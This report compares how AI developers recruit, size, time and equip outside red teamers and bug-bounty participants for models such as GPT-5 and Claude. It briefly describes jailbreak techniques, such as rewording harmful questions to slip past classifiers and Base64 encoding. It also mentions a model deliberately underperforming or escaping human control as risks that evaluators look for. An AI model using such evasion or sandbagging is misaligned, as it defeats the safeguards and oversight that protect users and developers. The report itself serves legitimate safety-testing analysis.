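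Amazon has been more open about the firms it hires to test Nova, its family of AI models. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025) names ActiveFence, which tested for problems such as hate speech, extremism and political misinformation, and Nemesys Insights, which assesses national security risks. For Nova Premier, a later model in the family, Amazon reported using Nemesys for weapons-related tests and METR for tests of automated AI research. It chose its partners partly for their red teaming with other developers, so some firms may be testing several companies' models. Amazon gets experienced testers this way without maintaining its own pool, but sharing firms may also spread the same blind spots across the industry.

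In November 2025, Amazon launched a private AI bug bounty for Nova and some of its AI applications, with rewards from $200 to $25,000 for problems including jailbreaks with security consequences and models helping people with dangerous weapons. The programme began with an event in Austin for professional security researchers and university teams, and Amazon planned to invite more people in early 2026. CyberScoop noted that inviting participants lets Amazon influence who gets access. Amazon described the programme as continuous, so it could become a standing pool like Anthropic's if the same people stay on. Anyone else can report security problems through Amazon's public bounty, which had already paid more than $55,000 for over 30 validated findings in AI applications.

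The university teams came from the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, an annual competition that Amazon sponsors. For the second year, which was to run from December 2025 to October 2026, Amazon planned to select up to ten teams and give each $250,000, with a further $700,000 in possible prizes. The grants are large compared with the bounties and pay for research whether or not a team finds a fault. However, they fund teams only for a fixed contest, and Amazon does not promise to call on them when it launches a model.

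### How the arrangements compare

Microsoft, Meta and xAI do not seem to have announced a standing pool of outside red teamers, though any of them may use outside testers without publicising it. The arrangements that developers have described differ mainly in whether the developer keeps individuals on call, signs up organisations, or pays people for what they find.

| Developer | Arrangement | Operator | Dates | Form |
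|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Red Teaming Network | OpenAI | Applications September to December 2023; current activity unclear | Standing pool of individual experts |
| Anthropic | Model Safety Bug Bounty Program | Anthropic, through HackerOne | New safeguard tests from August 2024; ongoing by March 2026 | Began as rounds, now a standing pool paid by results |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 cyber jailbreak programme | Anthropic, through HackerOne | From summer 2026 | Channel for reports |
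| Anthropic | Expert and government testing | Anthropic and its partners | From 2023 or earlier | Separate partnerships |
| Anthropic | External Researcher Access Program | Anthropic | Current form since July 2024 | Research credits, with no unreleased models |
| Google DeepMind | External Safety Testing Program | Google DeepMind, with outside groups | From 2023 | Repeated work with a small set of organisations |
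| Amazon | "Red teaming network" | Amazon | Mentioned by 2025 | Internal and external testers; structure undisclosed |
| Amazon | Outside testing firms | ActiveFence, Nemesys Insights, METR and others | Reported in 2025 | Separate engagements |
| Amazon | Private AI bug bounty | Amazon | From November 2025 | Continuous, invitation-only bounty |
| Amazon | Nova AI Challenge | Amazon, with university teams | Second year December 2025 to October 2026 | Sponsored contest |

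## Who can join, and how are members chosen?

Most of these programmes take applications online, but their selection criteria differ. OpenAI looked for experts in a wide range of subjects for its Red Teaming Network and did not require them to have worked with AI. Anthropic wanted participants in its bounty to be experienced security researchers or people who had already found jailbreaks. OpenAI invites testers it already trusts to its biology bounties and also considers new applicants.

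### OpenAI's network

When OpenAI opened its network in 2023, experts applied online and the company selected members on a rolling basis. OpenAI did not mention an interview or a trial task. New members got a first task only when OpenAI had a project that suited their expertise, which could take months or never happen.

OpenAI listed seven things it was looking for:

- proven knowledge or experience of a subject that would help with red teaming
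- a passion for making AI safer
- no conflicts of interest
- a mix of backgrounds, including people from groups that are usually underrepresented
- a wide spread of countries and regions
- a good command of at least two languages
- technical skill, though this was optional

OpenAI called these "some criteria", so there may have been others, and it did not explain how it weighed them. It also did not explain how it judged passion for AI safety, which almost any applicant could claim. Diversity of background and geography is a feature of a group, so OpenAI must have compared applicants with one another to some extent. A lawyer from Nairobi may have had a better chance than an equally qualified one from San Francisco. Rolling selection would have made it harder to balance the group, because OpenAI accepted some people before it had seen everyone who applied.

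OpenAI named 26 fields of interest and welcomed experts in others. The named fields fall roughly into five groups, though a few, such as biometrics, fit in more than one.

| Group | Fields OpenAI listed |
|---|---|
| Natural science | Biology, chemistry, physics |
| Social science, mind and language | Anthropology, cognitive science, economics, languages and linguistics, political science, psychology, sociology |
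| Computing and security | Alignment, biometrics, computer science, cybersecurity, human-computer interaction, steganography (hiding messages inside other content) |
| Professions | Education, finance, healthcare, law |
| Harms | Child safety, fairness and bias, misinformation and disinformation, persuasion, political use, privacy |

The list does not show how many people OpenAI wanted in each field. But half the fields are social sciences or deal with harms to people and politics, so OpenAI was clearly thinking about much more than weapons and hacking.

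OpenAI told applicants that experience with AI might help, but that it most valued their willingness to engage and bring their own perspective. This was practical because much of the testing needs no programming. According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI gives testers different interfaces for different campaigns. Some get API access to the model, which lets them automate their tests. Others use something like the ordinary ChatGPT website, or a platform that shows several of the model's replies side by side. A child-safety specialist could use either without writing code.

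### OpenAI's biology bounties

For the first biology bounty, in July 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked applicants for their name, affiliation, a brief track record and a 150-word plan. Applicants and any collaborators needed existing ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI then moved the people it accepted onto a bounty platform. Everyone had the same single task, which was to find a prompt that would unlock a set of questions.

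OpenAI asked for the same information in the GPT-5 round. When it made the bounty an ongoing programme in July 2026, it asked only for the applicant's name, affiliation and experience, and did not explain why it had dropped the attack plan. A plan for attacking one model would quickly go out of date in a programme that moves from model to model, and 150 words probably revealed little about an applicant's skill.

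OpenAI probably reviewed new applicants quickly. Testing for the ChatGPT agent bounty began the day applications closed, and testing for GPT-5 began one day after applications for that bounty closed. OpenAI accepted people as they applied, but unless it let some start late, it cannot have spent long reviewing those who applied near the deadline.

According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, the specialist reviews applications to the biology bounty and invites "known experts when appropriate". OpenAI wanted someone with at least eight years of technical experience with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, so it evidently intended a subject expert to judge the applicants. The specialist would also lead the final review of biological risk before OpenAI paid an award.

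Newcomers to these bounties therefore compete for places with people OpenAI already knows. OpenAI has not published how many people are on its list of "trusted bio red-teamers" or what vetting they went through.

### Anthropic's bounty

Anthropic now takes applications through an online form and reviews them as they arrive. Applicants need a HackerOne account, where successful ones receive an invitation. They then use an email alias from HackerOne to open an account on the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers. The alias presumably helps Anthropic tell a participant's attacks from an ordinary user's. Participants may use the test model only for authorised red teaming. Once they have the model and the set of questions, they can start work without waiting for a suitable project.

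In 2024, Anthropic invited applications from experienced AI security researchers and from people with "demonstrated expertise" in finding jailbreaks. It asked for similar qualifications in May 2025. Its current instructions list no qualifications, although the application form may still include questions about experience.

Developers had practical reasons to select testers, as well as concerns about trust. In 2024, Anthropic said that starting with invited testers would let it refine its processes and give participants timely feedback. Its staff could handle a limited number of reports, and each report of a universal jailbreak takes some work to check.

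*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how Anthropic chose people for the 2024 round. Applicants described their experience with jailbreaking and answered open-ended questions. Anthropic had its own model, Claude 3 Opus, grade the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and invited the applicants with the highest scores. It invited 405 people in total, including six it had found in other ways.

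Grading applications with a model is fast, but it seems an odd choice when many applicants specialise in manipulating language models. Ethics is also hard to judge from written answers, since someone who wanted to misuse a jailbreak would presumably know what to write. Anthropic had some protection against bad choices because it logged participants' queries and could see what they were doing. It is unclear whether Anthropic still selects people this way.

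| Step | OpenAI Red Teaming Network | OpenAI biology bounties | Anthropic bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Online; contents of the form not published | Short form: name, affiliation and experience, with a plan in the 2025 rounds | Online form; in 2024, jailbreaking experience and open-ended questions |
| Preferred testers | Experts in many fields, with or without AI experience | Known biology red teamers, plus applicants with relevant experience | In 2024 and 2025, experienced red teamers or people who had found jailbreaks |
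| Review | Rolling; method not published | Rolling; a biosafety specialist's job includes reviewing applications | Rolling; in 2024, Claude 3 Opus scored the answers |
| Accounts | Not specified | ChatGPT, then the bounty platform | HackerOne and Claude Console |
| First task | A suitable project, if one comes up | A fixed set of questions | A fixed set of questions |

Testers in all three programmes work under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI pays network members for their time on projects, while bounty participants earn money only for results.

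### Broad knowledge or skill at attack

OpenAI's call for network members reflects the idea that a good tester knows something the company's staff do not. People often miss faults in subjects or cultures they don't know well. Ahmad and colleagues argue that systems with many uses need testing by people with different perspectives and worldviews, and they suggest varying testers' education, gender and age as well as their profession. In the GPT-4o campaign, for example, testers had a wide range of voices and accents, and their data helped OpenAI build tests of how well the model dealt with different speakers. A small team of expert jailbreakers who all spoke alike could not have provided this data.

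Recruiting people from underrepresented groups can also put them at risk. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming can cause psychological harm because testers have to think like attackers and deal with harmful content. They are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups, who may draw out abuse aimed at people like them. They recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent.

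The bounties, particularly Anthropic's, reflect the idea that a good tester is someone who can defeat safeguards. This makes most sense when a developer wants to know whether a safeguard works. If many experienced attackers spend weeks trying to get past a classifier and fail, the developer has fairly good evidence that it is hard to beat, at least for people like them. The developer would learn very little from the failure of a historian who had never tried to jailbreak a model.

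Better safeguards may partly explain why OpenAI's calls have become narrower since 2023. Some early versions of GPT-4 had few safeguards, so a chemist could find dangerous answers by asking good questions. A chemist testing a 2026 model protected by trained refusals and separate classifiers might ask equally good questions and get nothing useful. Ahmad and colleagues wrote in 2024 that more robust models might take more effort to jailbreak.

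A tester who is good at attacking models still needs to know the subject. In Anthropic's 2024 round, most testers got past the input classifier by rewording harmful questions, often replacing dangerous terms with vaguer ones. When Sharma and colleagues read answers that the automatic grader had scored highly, they found many that looked harmful but lacked the detail a person would need to act on them. In one case, a question about extracting a toxin produced a general guide to extracting compounds from plants, which a toxicologist would probably have recognized as not much use.

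Anthropic can accept testers without this knowledge because it writes the questions and grades the answers itself, and gets advice from subject experts through separate partnerships. A broad network is still better at finding dangers that nobody at the company has thought of.

Ahmad and colleagues also expected that as models get better at reasoning, people would need more knowledge to judge how risky the models' answers are. Developers may increasingly want testers who know the science and can also break safeguards. Such testers are probably rare, at least in biology, which would explain why OpenAI keeps a list.

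*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a policy paper, warns that developers who choose their own red teamers may get too narrow a range of expertise and values, and could gain too much control over the safety evaluation. A vetted list seems likely to narrow that range further, since each round favours people the developer has already approved. The paper also discusses safety bounties, which it treats as open to members of the public who have not been vetted as red teamers are. The private jailbreak bounties that OpenAI and Anthropic later set up are much more selective.

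Developers have good reason to be selective, because a tester who finds a new way to extract dangerous information could share it or use it. Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict controls on access for this reason. Opening a biology bounty to everyone would bring in more ideas, but it would also encourage a larger and less accountable group to look for working attacks. Developers would have much less reason to vet testers for a bounty on rude language or bias.

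### Who gets in

Outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI followed its criteria for the network, because the company does not appear to have published how many people applied, how many it accepted, or which countries and professions the members came from. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI lists the people and organisations that take part in its red teaming. The names can help outsiders look up testers' backgrounds, but they do not show who belonged to the network or why OpenAI chose them.

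Members have published little about how they were selected. Paul Röttger described being approached by OpenAI to test GPT-4, but that was before the network existed. One of the few later accounts comes from ControlPlane, a security consultancy, which credits its employee Torin van den Bulk with testing GPT-4o, o3-mini, the web-browsing agent Operator and the research tool Deep Research. It refers readers to the network's page, which implies he was a member. If he was, OpenAI was still using the network in early 2025, when it released the last three of these.

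Van den Bulk worked for a security firm, so he would probably have been an attractive candidate for a bounty too. We therefore can't tell from his case whether OpenAI made much use of the anthropologists and economists it invited to apply. ControlPlane describes OpenAI's outside testers as "vetted", but OpenAI did not explain in its call for members what vetting it would do.

Better evidence about Anthropic's 2024 round suggests that Anthropic was less strict than its announcement implied. Applicants could describe themselves as full-time bug-bounty hunters, as part-timers or hobbyists, or as "new and looking to get started". Sharma and colleagues report that a fair number of the people Anthropic invited were full-time bounty hunters and that most had jailbreaking experience, which implies that some had none. Anthropic may have been willing to take beginners who wrote good answers because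 it wanted a large group. These reports depend on what applicants said about themselves, so the true level of experience could be higher or lower.

### Conflicts of interest

OpenAI's requirement that network members have no conflicts of interest is the hardest criterion to assess, because OpenAI did not define a conflict or describe how it would check for one. It might have been worried about testers with ties to a competitor, who could profit from seeing an unreleased model, or about testers with ties to OpenAI, who could be reluctant to criticise it.

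Ahmad and colleagues raise a concern close to the first of these worries, acknowledging that red teamers often have research interests or other stakes outside their testing and that early access could give them an unfair advantage in research or business. They write that this "needs addressing" but do not describe a procedure. If OpenAI had applied its criterion strictly, it would probably have excluded many of the best-qualified applicants, since an expert on AI and biology is quite likely to have a grant, a company or a paper that depends on the subject.

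Specialist firms face the same difficulty. Haize Labs, which tests AI models for other companies, took part in the red teaming of GPT-4o. Its chief executive, Leonard Tang, told Sherwood News that models needed a third-party tester "totally divorced from any sort of conflict of interest". Tang and others from Haize Labs also co-wrote *Constitutional Classifiers* with a group made up mostly of Anthropic employees. A strict rule against ties to competitors would presumably have excluded a firm in this position, though such ties don't mean that its testing was biased, and experience with several developers may well make its staff better at the job.

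Academic groups can have similar ties. In July 2026, NYU (2026) announced that Microsoft had selected its Alignment Research Group for a new External Red Team Alliance and given the group an unrestricted $25,000 gift. Microsoft's AI Red Team leads the alliance, which is meant to strengthen safety and security research through work with universities and technical experts. It is unclear whether members will test unreleased Microsoft models. Sam Bowman, who leads the NYU group, is another co-author of *Constitutional Classifiers*.

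Developers could deal with many conflicts of interest by asking testers to declare their interests and publishing the declarations, as many medical journals do for authors. OpenAI already asks bounty applicants for their affiliation, which would let it spot someone who works for a rival, but it has not said whether it uses the answer that way.

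## How many people take part, and how often are they called on?

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many people belong to its Red Teaming Network. It has published the number of testers for some launches, and the largest is for GPT-5, released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), over 400 outside testers and experts spent more than 5,000 hours red-teaming the model. They averaged roughly 12 hours each, but some did far more than others, and OpenAI did not say how many were network members. In 2023, it had told applicants to the network that they might work as little as five hours a year.

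### Pool, cohort and launch total

Three numbers are easy to confuse: the size of the pool, the size of the cohort in one campaign, and the launch total, which counts everyone outside the company who worked on a model across all its campaigns.

For GPT-5, OpenAI described a cohort of 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement, who tested whether the model would help someone plan a violent attack. Another cohort had 19 people with doctorates in biology. Both groups presumably count towards the launch total of over 400 testers. The size of GPT-5's red team therefore depends on which group is counted, and none of these figures is the size of the network.

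The launch total sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the size of the network. The network could have more than 400 members, because OpenAI never meant to use all of them for each model. It could also have far fewer, because many of the people who tested GPT-5 may have come through other organisations. FAR.AI, a research organisation, and Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in breaking AI models, both took part in the testing.

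Anthropic's 2024 bounty round is a rare case with figures for both invited and active participants. Anthropic invited 405 people, nearly all of whom had applied, but Sharma and colleagues counted only 183 active participants, so more than half of those invited did little or nothing. OpenAI's network may well have a similar gap between members and active testers. The gap could be wider, since members can do nothing until OpenAI contacts them, and many experts who signed up in 2023 have probably changed jobs or lost interest.

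### Headcounts since GPT-4

The number of red teamers OpenAI reported at launch rose from more than 50 for GPT-4 to more than 100 for GPT-4o and over 400 for GPT-5. This is not good evidence that the network grew, because the GPT-4 group worked before the network existed and the later totals may include firms' employees and contest entrants as well as individual experts. OpenAI also ran more separate campaigns for GPT-5, some on an internal testing platform, some through the API and some inside ChatGPT.

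The fullest published account of where testers came from is for GPT-4o. Its testers had backgrounds in 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages, which was particularly useful because people talk to the model aloud.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes outside campaigns against the model's biology and cybersecurity safeguards but does not report how many people took part or how long they spent. It also mentions nearly 200 early-access partners, but they gave feedback on real uses of the model before release and were not red teamers.

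For the next model, OpenAI emphasised machine time. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes safeguard testing as "more intensive than for any earlier release" and reports over 700,000 GPU hours spent on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 years on one chip equivalent to Nvidia's A100. OpenAI added that expert humans and external testers had also looked for gaps, but gave no figure for either. Testing could therefore have become more intensive overall while the number of people stayed the same or fell.

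The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also does not give the number of outsiders involved. It mentions "rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing" and new rounds of automated red teaming.

The table puts these figures beside those for Anthropic's bounty and Google's first Gemini models. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model or round | Outside testers | Hours | Countries and languages | Testing period |
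|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | More than 50 | – | Mostly ties to English-speaking Western countries | Six months |
| GPT-4o (2024) | More than 100 | – | 29 countries, 45 languages | Early March to late June 2024 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Over 400 | More than 5,000 | – | One to three weeks for most tests with a stated length; several weeks for Microsoft |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | – | – | – | 2 to 9 April for one outside evaluator |
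| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | No total in the card's summary | Over 700,000 GPU hours of automated search; no human total in the summary | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No total in the card's summary | No total in the summary | – | – |
| Gemini Ultra (2023) | A small set of organisations | – | – | Several weeks |
| Anthropic bounty, 2024 round | 405 invited, 183 active | More than 3,000 (estimate) | – | About two months |
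| Anthropic bounty, May 2025 round | – | – | – | Until 18 May 2025 |
| Anthropic bounty on Claude Opus 4 | – | – | – | From 22 May 2025 |

The 2024 round of Anthropic's bounty averaged about 16 hours for each active participant, or about 7 for each person invited. Both averages are rough because Sharma and colleagues estimated the total hours. When Anthropic announced the May 2025 round, it did not say how many researchers had returned from the earlier programme or how many new ones it wanted.

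Counting participants by round makes less sense now that Anthropic's bounty runs continuously. The number of people who submit something each month would be more useful, but Anthropic does not seem to report it.

### What the GPT-5 average hides

The GPT-5 average of 12.5 hours per person is 5,000 hours divided by 400 people. Both totals are lower bounds, because OpenAI wrote "more than" 5,000 and "over" 400. If the true totals were 5,000 to 6,000 hours and 400 to 500 people, the average could be anywhere from 10 to 15 hours.

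This uncertainty matters less than the differences between testers. The biologists who looked for jailbreaks through the API put in a total of about 380 hours over ten days, or 20 hours each. That is the only GPT-5 campaign for which OpenAI gave both the number of testers and the hours they worked.

| GPT-5 testing | People | Hours | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent attack planning | 25 | – | – |
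| Biology jailbreaks through the API | 19 | About 380 | Ten days |
| Prompt injection | Two outside groups | – | Two weeks |
| FAR.AI | – | 80 | One week |
| Gray Swan arena | – | – (28,367 attempts) | – |
| Microsoft AI Red Team | More than 70 | – | Several weeks |
| METR | – | – | Three weeks |

The biologists and FAR.AI together account for 460 hours, about 9% of the reported minimum. The other 4,500 hours or more have no public breakdown. A minority of testers may well have done most of the work. If 100 people had worked 30 hours each, for example, the other 300 would have averaged less than seven hours, and a typical tester would have done about half the overall average.

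It is also unclear whom OpenAI counted. Gray Swan's participants made 28,367 attempts to get dangerous biological information out of GPT-5, and some of them may have tried a few prompts and left. If the 400 includes these participants, the experts OpenAI hired probably worked longer than 12 hours on average. Otherwise, many more than 400 people may have attacked the model.

There is a similar question about Microsoft, which had more than 70 of its own security and safety experts test GPT-5 by hand, alongside automated attacks. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its staff are outsiders only in a fairly weak sense. If OpenAI counted them in its launch total, they would make up about a sixth of it.

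Most outside testers of GPT-5 cannot have spent months on it, since their combined 5,000 hours equal about two and a half years of full-time work for one person. Even so, hours are a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. OpenAI reported that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards in six hours of expert work.

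### How often a member can expect a call

OpenAI set a minimum of 5 to 10 hours a year for its red teaming network and told applicants in 2023 that it would "emphasize new perspectives" in later campaigns.

OpenAI's preference for new testers could reduce how often it calls on each member, since an expert who has tested one model might lose a place on the next to someone who has not. The policy makes sense if OpenAI wants to find unfamiliar problems, because the same people tend to try the same things. But it gives up some of the benefit of a standing pool, whose experienced members know where earlier models were weak. OpenAI did not say how it would balance new testers against experienced ones, and it does not seem to have published how often it calls on members.

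Testers working the 2023 minimum probably could not have done most of the GPT-5 testing. Supplying 5,000 hours would take the entire annual commitment of 500 people at 10 hours a year, or 1,000 people at five, leaving them no hours for OpenAI's other models that year. Either the network's active members work much longer than the minimum, or most of the hours come from people outside it. The biologists' 20 hours in ten days equal two to four years of the minimum commitment.

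OpenAI has also been releasing models quickly. It published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March 2026, and cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra followed after gaps of seven, eleven and eight weeks. Someone who spent 12 hours testing each of the four models would have worked 48 hours in six months, which is manageable for a freelance security tester but probably too much for most practising doctors or lawyers. There were smaller releases in between, such as GPT-5.4 mini, which came 12 days after GPT-5.4 Thinking. A developer releasing models this often would have good reason to rotate its testers or rely on specialist firms whose staff do this work full time.

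Some evidence suggests that OpenAI calls on certain people repeatedly. OpenAI reported that half of the 19 biologists who attacked GPT-5 through the API had substantial experience of red-teaming its earlier models in the same way. It chose the other half for their background in computational biology. This mix of experienced and new testers is close to what OpenAI promised in 2023, although it did not say whether any of the 19 belonged to the network. Torin van den Bulk, a ControlPlane employee who seems to have been a member, tested four OpenAI models and products, three of which came out within weeks of one another in early 2025. OpenAI must have called on him much more often than on a member who gave five hours a year.

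A developer can also reuse a tester's work without calling on the tester again, so one person's attack can contribute to several launches. For GPT-5, OpenAI reused a set of difficult prompts that red teamers with biosafety-related doctorates had written and that it had already used to test ChatGPT agent. For GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan tested the model against 1,810 selected attacks from contests held earlier in 2026, according to OpenAI. OpenAI also checked that the jailbreaks it had found in previous testing periods no longer worked. Reuse makes it easier to check for old weaknesses and should leave developers freer to call on people to look for new ones.

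Reused attacks have limits, however, because developers can train models to resist them. A model that blocks known attacks might still fail against a new one, so someone has to keep producing new attacks.

### How long testers get before a launch

The length of a testing period limits both what testers can attempt and how many hours they can work. The GPT-4 testers had six months. Since then, developers and evaluators have mostly reported much shorter periods, though these usually cover a single organisation or campaign rather than all the testing for a launch.

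METR complained publicly about its test of o3 in April 2025. It said that it had tested the model in a relatively short time with simple agent set-ups, and that it expected the model could do better if METR put in more effort. This is a serious problem for a test of dangerous capabilities, because a rushed evaluator is more likely to underestimate a model than to overestimate it.

OpenAI reported a roughly similar length of time when the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies how long any outside evaluator had continuous access before release. For o3, it chose "more than two weeks" rather than the next option, "more than three weeks", so the longest period was probably between two and three weeks. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, chose "more than three weeks" but preferred not to name its evaluators, so its answer is harder to check.

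OpenAI also told the institute that it let evaluators send more queries than ordinary customers could, up to a cap. A cap can matter as much as the time allowed for testing when an evaluator runs thousands of automated tests, but it would matter much less to a network member who types prompts by hand.

METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks. OpenAI gave it all the key background information it asked for and let it read the model's reasoning in some of the tests. METR thought this information made it much more confident in its conclusions than it had been in earlier pre-release evaluations. This suggests that good access can partly make up for a short testing period.

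METR also noted that a few more weeks of testing before release would not catch some risks in time. If it had found that GPT-5 posed a serious risk of sabotage or of escaping human control, the best time to act would already have passed, because OpenAI was using the model internally and someone could have stolen it. To catch such risks earlier, evaluators would need access during training, or would have to judge whether the next, somewhat stronger model would still be safe. METR did the latter for GPT-5.

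Some red teamers had less time with GPT-5 than METR did. The biologists had ten days and FAR.AI had one week, while Microsoft's team worked on the model for several weeks. A short campaign may allow testers to try many variations of a known attack, but it leaves little time to learn how several layers of safeguards work together. The two groups that tested for prompt injection over two weeks still reported their findings early enough for OpenAI to change some safeguards before release.

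The 2026 reports do not clearly show that testers are getting more time. According to OpenAI, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April, finishing two weeks before the model's release on 23 April. METR had three weeks with GPT-5, but the two organisations were doing different work, so the comparison is only suggestive. SecureBio tested two pre-release versions that differed slightly from the one OpenAI launched, and planned to repeat its evaluations on the final model. It did not systematically check whether the safeguards would withstand jailbreaks.

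After UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several changes to the safeguards. The institute could not confirm that the final configuration worked, because the version it received had a configuration problem. An extra week might have given OpenAI time to supply a corrected version, though it did not say that lack of time was the reason. A developer that schedules outside testing close to a launch has little time to correct such mistakes, and may release a model before anyone outside has checked the revised safeguards.

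Some testers now have much more time, but mainly after release. Participants in Anthropic's bounty and OpenAI's biology bounty can keep attacking a model for weeks or months while the public is using it. OpenAI also promised to run automated red teaming continuously after the GPT-5.6 launch, and to reproduce, fix and retest reported jailbreaks. Testing after release probably catches many faults that a ten-day campaign would miss, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether to release the model.

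## How are testers matched to a particular model launch?

OpenAI starts with the risks it expects from a new model and then looks for people with the knowledge to test for them. It published this procedure in 2024, and its later system cards are broadly consistent with it. By September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, it was relying heavily on specialist organisations for outside testing. It does not seem to have explained how it chooses between individual experts with similar qualifications.

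### OpenAI's published procedure

Before OpenAI invites testers, its staff work out how the model could cause harm, which is called threat modelling. They look at early test results for signs of new capabilities, at content problems with earlier models, and at how people are likely to use the new one. Ahmad and colleagues recommend attaching a question or hypothesis to each area of testing: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" For a model that writes good code, staff might suspect that it would let an amateur criminal break into the systems of small businesses. Such a hypothesis helps staff decide which testers to look for and gives the testers a claim to check.

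Staff usually choose the initial areas to test because they know how the company built the model and see the early results before anyone else. An internal red team may also try the model first and suggest where outsiders should look. The outside testers can then narrow or widen the areas. Because staff choose first, the cohort may lack a specialist who would recognise a danger that nobody at OpenAI has thought of.

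Ahmad and colleagues list testing areas ranging from law and medicine to election campaigns and weapons, with sample questions that require different kinds of knowledge. In law and medicine, testers might check whether the model has become overconfident or invents more citations. In the natural sciences, they might ask whether it makes dangerous work faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise. A lawyer can spot an invented court case fairly quickly, but only someone who has done similar laboratory work can judge how much expertise the model replaces. Staff also decide whether an area needs human testers, since a reliable benchmark may already cover it.

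OpenAI then chooses the cohort, perhaps partly from the standing pool, and decides which version of the model the cohort will see.

Next, OpenAI gives the testers instructions and an interface. The instructions may describe the model's known strengths and limits, its safeguards, the risks to concentrate on, and how to record findings. When OpenAI wants to discover unfamiliar risks, it often leaves the instructions open-ended. For a more structured test, it may set the subjects, the imagined attackers and the format of the findings in advance. An interface like the ordinary ChatGPT page encourages testers to explore, while a data-labelling tool leads them through specific tasks and produces tidier data.

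After the campaign, staff sort the records. They check whether an existing policy covers each example and whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they may have to write one or change how they want the model to behave.

Staff can then turn some of the testers' prompts into automated tests. In DALL·E 3, a language model rewrites the user's request before passing it to the image generator. The red team found gaps in the safeguards against misleading images, sexual content and pictures of self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like some of the testers' own, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the language model refused each forbidden request or rewrote it into an acceptable one.

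A tester's discovery can also start a new line of research. GPT-4's testers found that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, a common way of writing data as ordinary characters. OpenAI then studied whether one model could encrypt or compress a passage so that another could recover it.

Ahmad and colleagues encourage developers to build repeatable tests because campaigns with human experts take a lot of time and money. The paper also acknowledges that developers keep changing their models and old findings may no longer apply, a problem repeatable tests help with. But an automated test built from testers' prompts will mostly catch variations on what the testers have already found.

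### Four levels of access

Ahmad and colleagues describe four versions of a model that testers might see, though they call the list illustrative. A developer can use several of these versions for one launch.

| Version | What testers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Early signs of what the model can do, in time to influence its later training | Abilities that appear only after further training, and how safe the released model will be |
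| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether trained refusals work, and what further training has added | How well the finished product's protections work |
| Before release, with safeguards on the model and the system around it | Whether some of the outer protections, such as filters, also work | The effect of account bans, monitoring and the company's response to abuse |
| After release | How the whole product, including its tools and account enforcement, holds up | Any chance to fix a problem before the public can use the model |

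The earliest version of a model is a limited guide to its capabilities, because a model that has not been through the later stages of training is harder to use and generally doesn't show everything it could do. A tester who got poor answers from it might wrongly conclude that the finished model would be harmless. Developers also have to prepare such a version specially, and they may learn little from its failures if later training would have fixed them anyway.

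Helpful-only models avoid some of these problems because testers can see more of what a capable model knows without having to get past refusals. These models do not fit neatly into the four levels because they have had further training, but not the training that would make them safe to release.

The third version in the table can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it will be in public. Someone who tries 500 jailbreaks before release may succeed on the last attempt, whereas an ordinary user might have lost their account by then. But real attackers can open new accounts and keep trying for months.

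In its 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI said that by default it gives third-party evaluators models intended for public use, with deeper access when an assessment requires it. For GPT-5, organisations working on cybersecurity and biology tested versions with and without safeguards. Several other organisations could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. This could help them notice deliberate underperformance, which might be impossible to detect from the answers alone. OpenAI did not say whether it offers the same access to individual red teamers, although its biology panel used a helpful-only model.

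### How the cohort changes with the model

The expertise OpenAI needs from testers can vary widely from one launch to the next. Ahmad and colleagues report that its priorities for GPT-4 included the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act on its own or seek power. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI found it more relevant for testers to have experience with misleading images and with bias in how pictures represent people.

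The expertise testers need depends on what the system produces. GPT-4 could explain a chemical process or help find a flaw in a program, so a chemist or security researcher could check its answers. DALL·E 3 produces pictures, which would give a chemist little to check. Someone who studies propaganda might see how a fake news photograph could mislead people, and someone familiar with stereotypes might notice, for example, that the system kept drawing doctors as men.

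A smaller change can also require new testers. For example, scientists assessed how well OpenAI's o1 reasoning models could develop protocols for biological experiments and how the models handled laboratory safety.

OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its methods instead of attacking the model. Before releasing the open-weight gpt-oss models, it wanted to know whether someone could retrain them to be dangerous. Few organisations outside the major AI companies have the equipment and skills for such large experiments, so OpenAI ran them itself and asked outside assessors to review the methods and results over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final experiments in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting the others. This was probably a better use of the assessors' time than running smaller experiments themselves, though they depended on OpenAI for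 the evidence they reviewed.

### GPT-5's three groups of campaigns

OpenAI sorted its red-teaming campaigns for GPT-5 into three groups by where the testing took place: Pre-Deployment Research, on an internal testing platform; API Safeguards Testing; and In-Product Safeguards Testing, inside ChatGPT. It tested individual layers of protection and then the finished product from end to end. A developer needs to test both the API and ChatGPT because a jailbreak that works in one may fail in the other.

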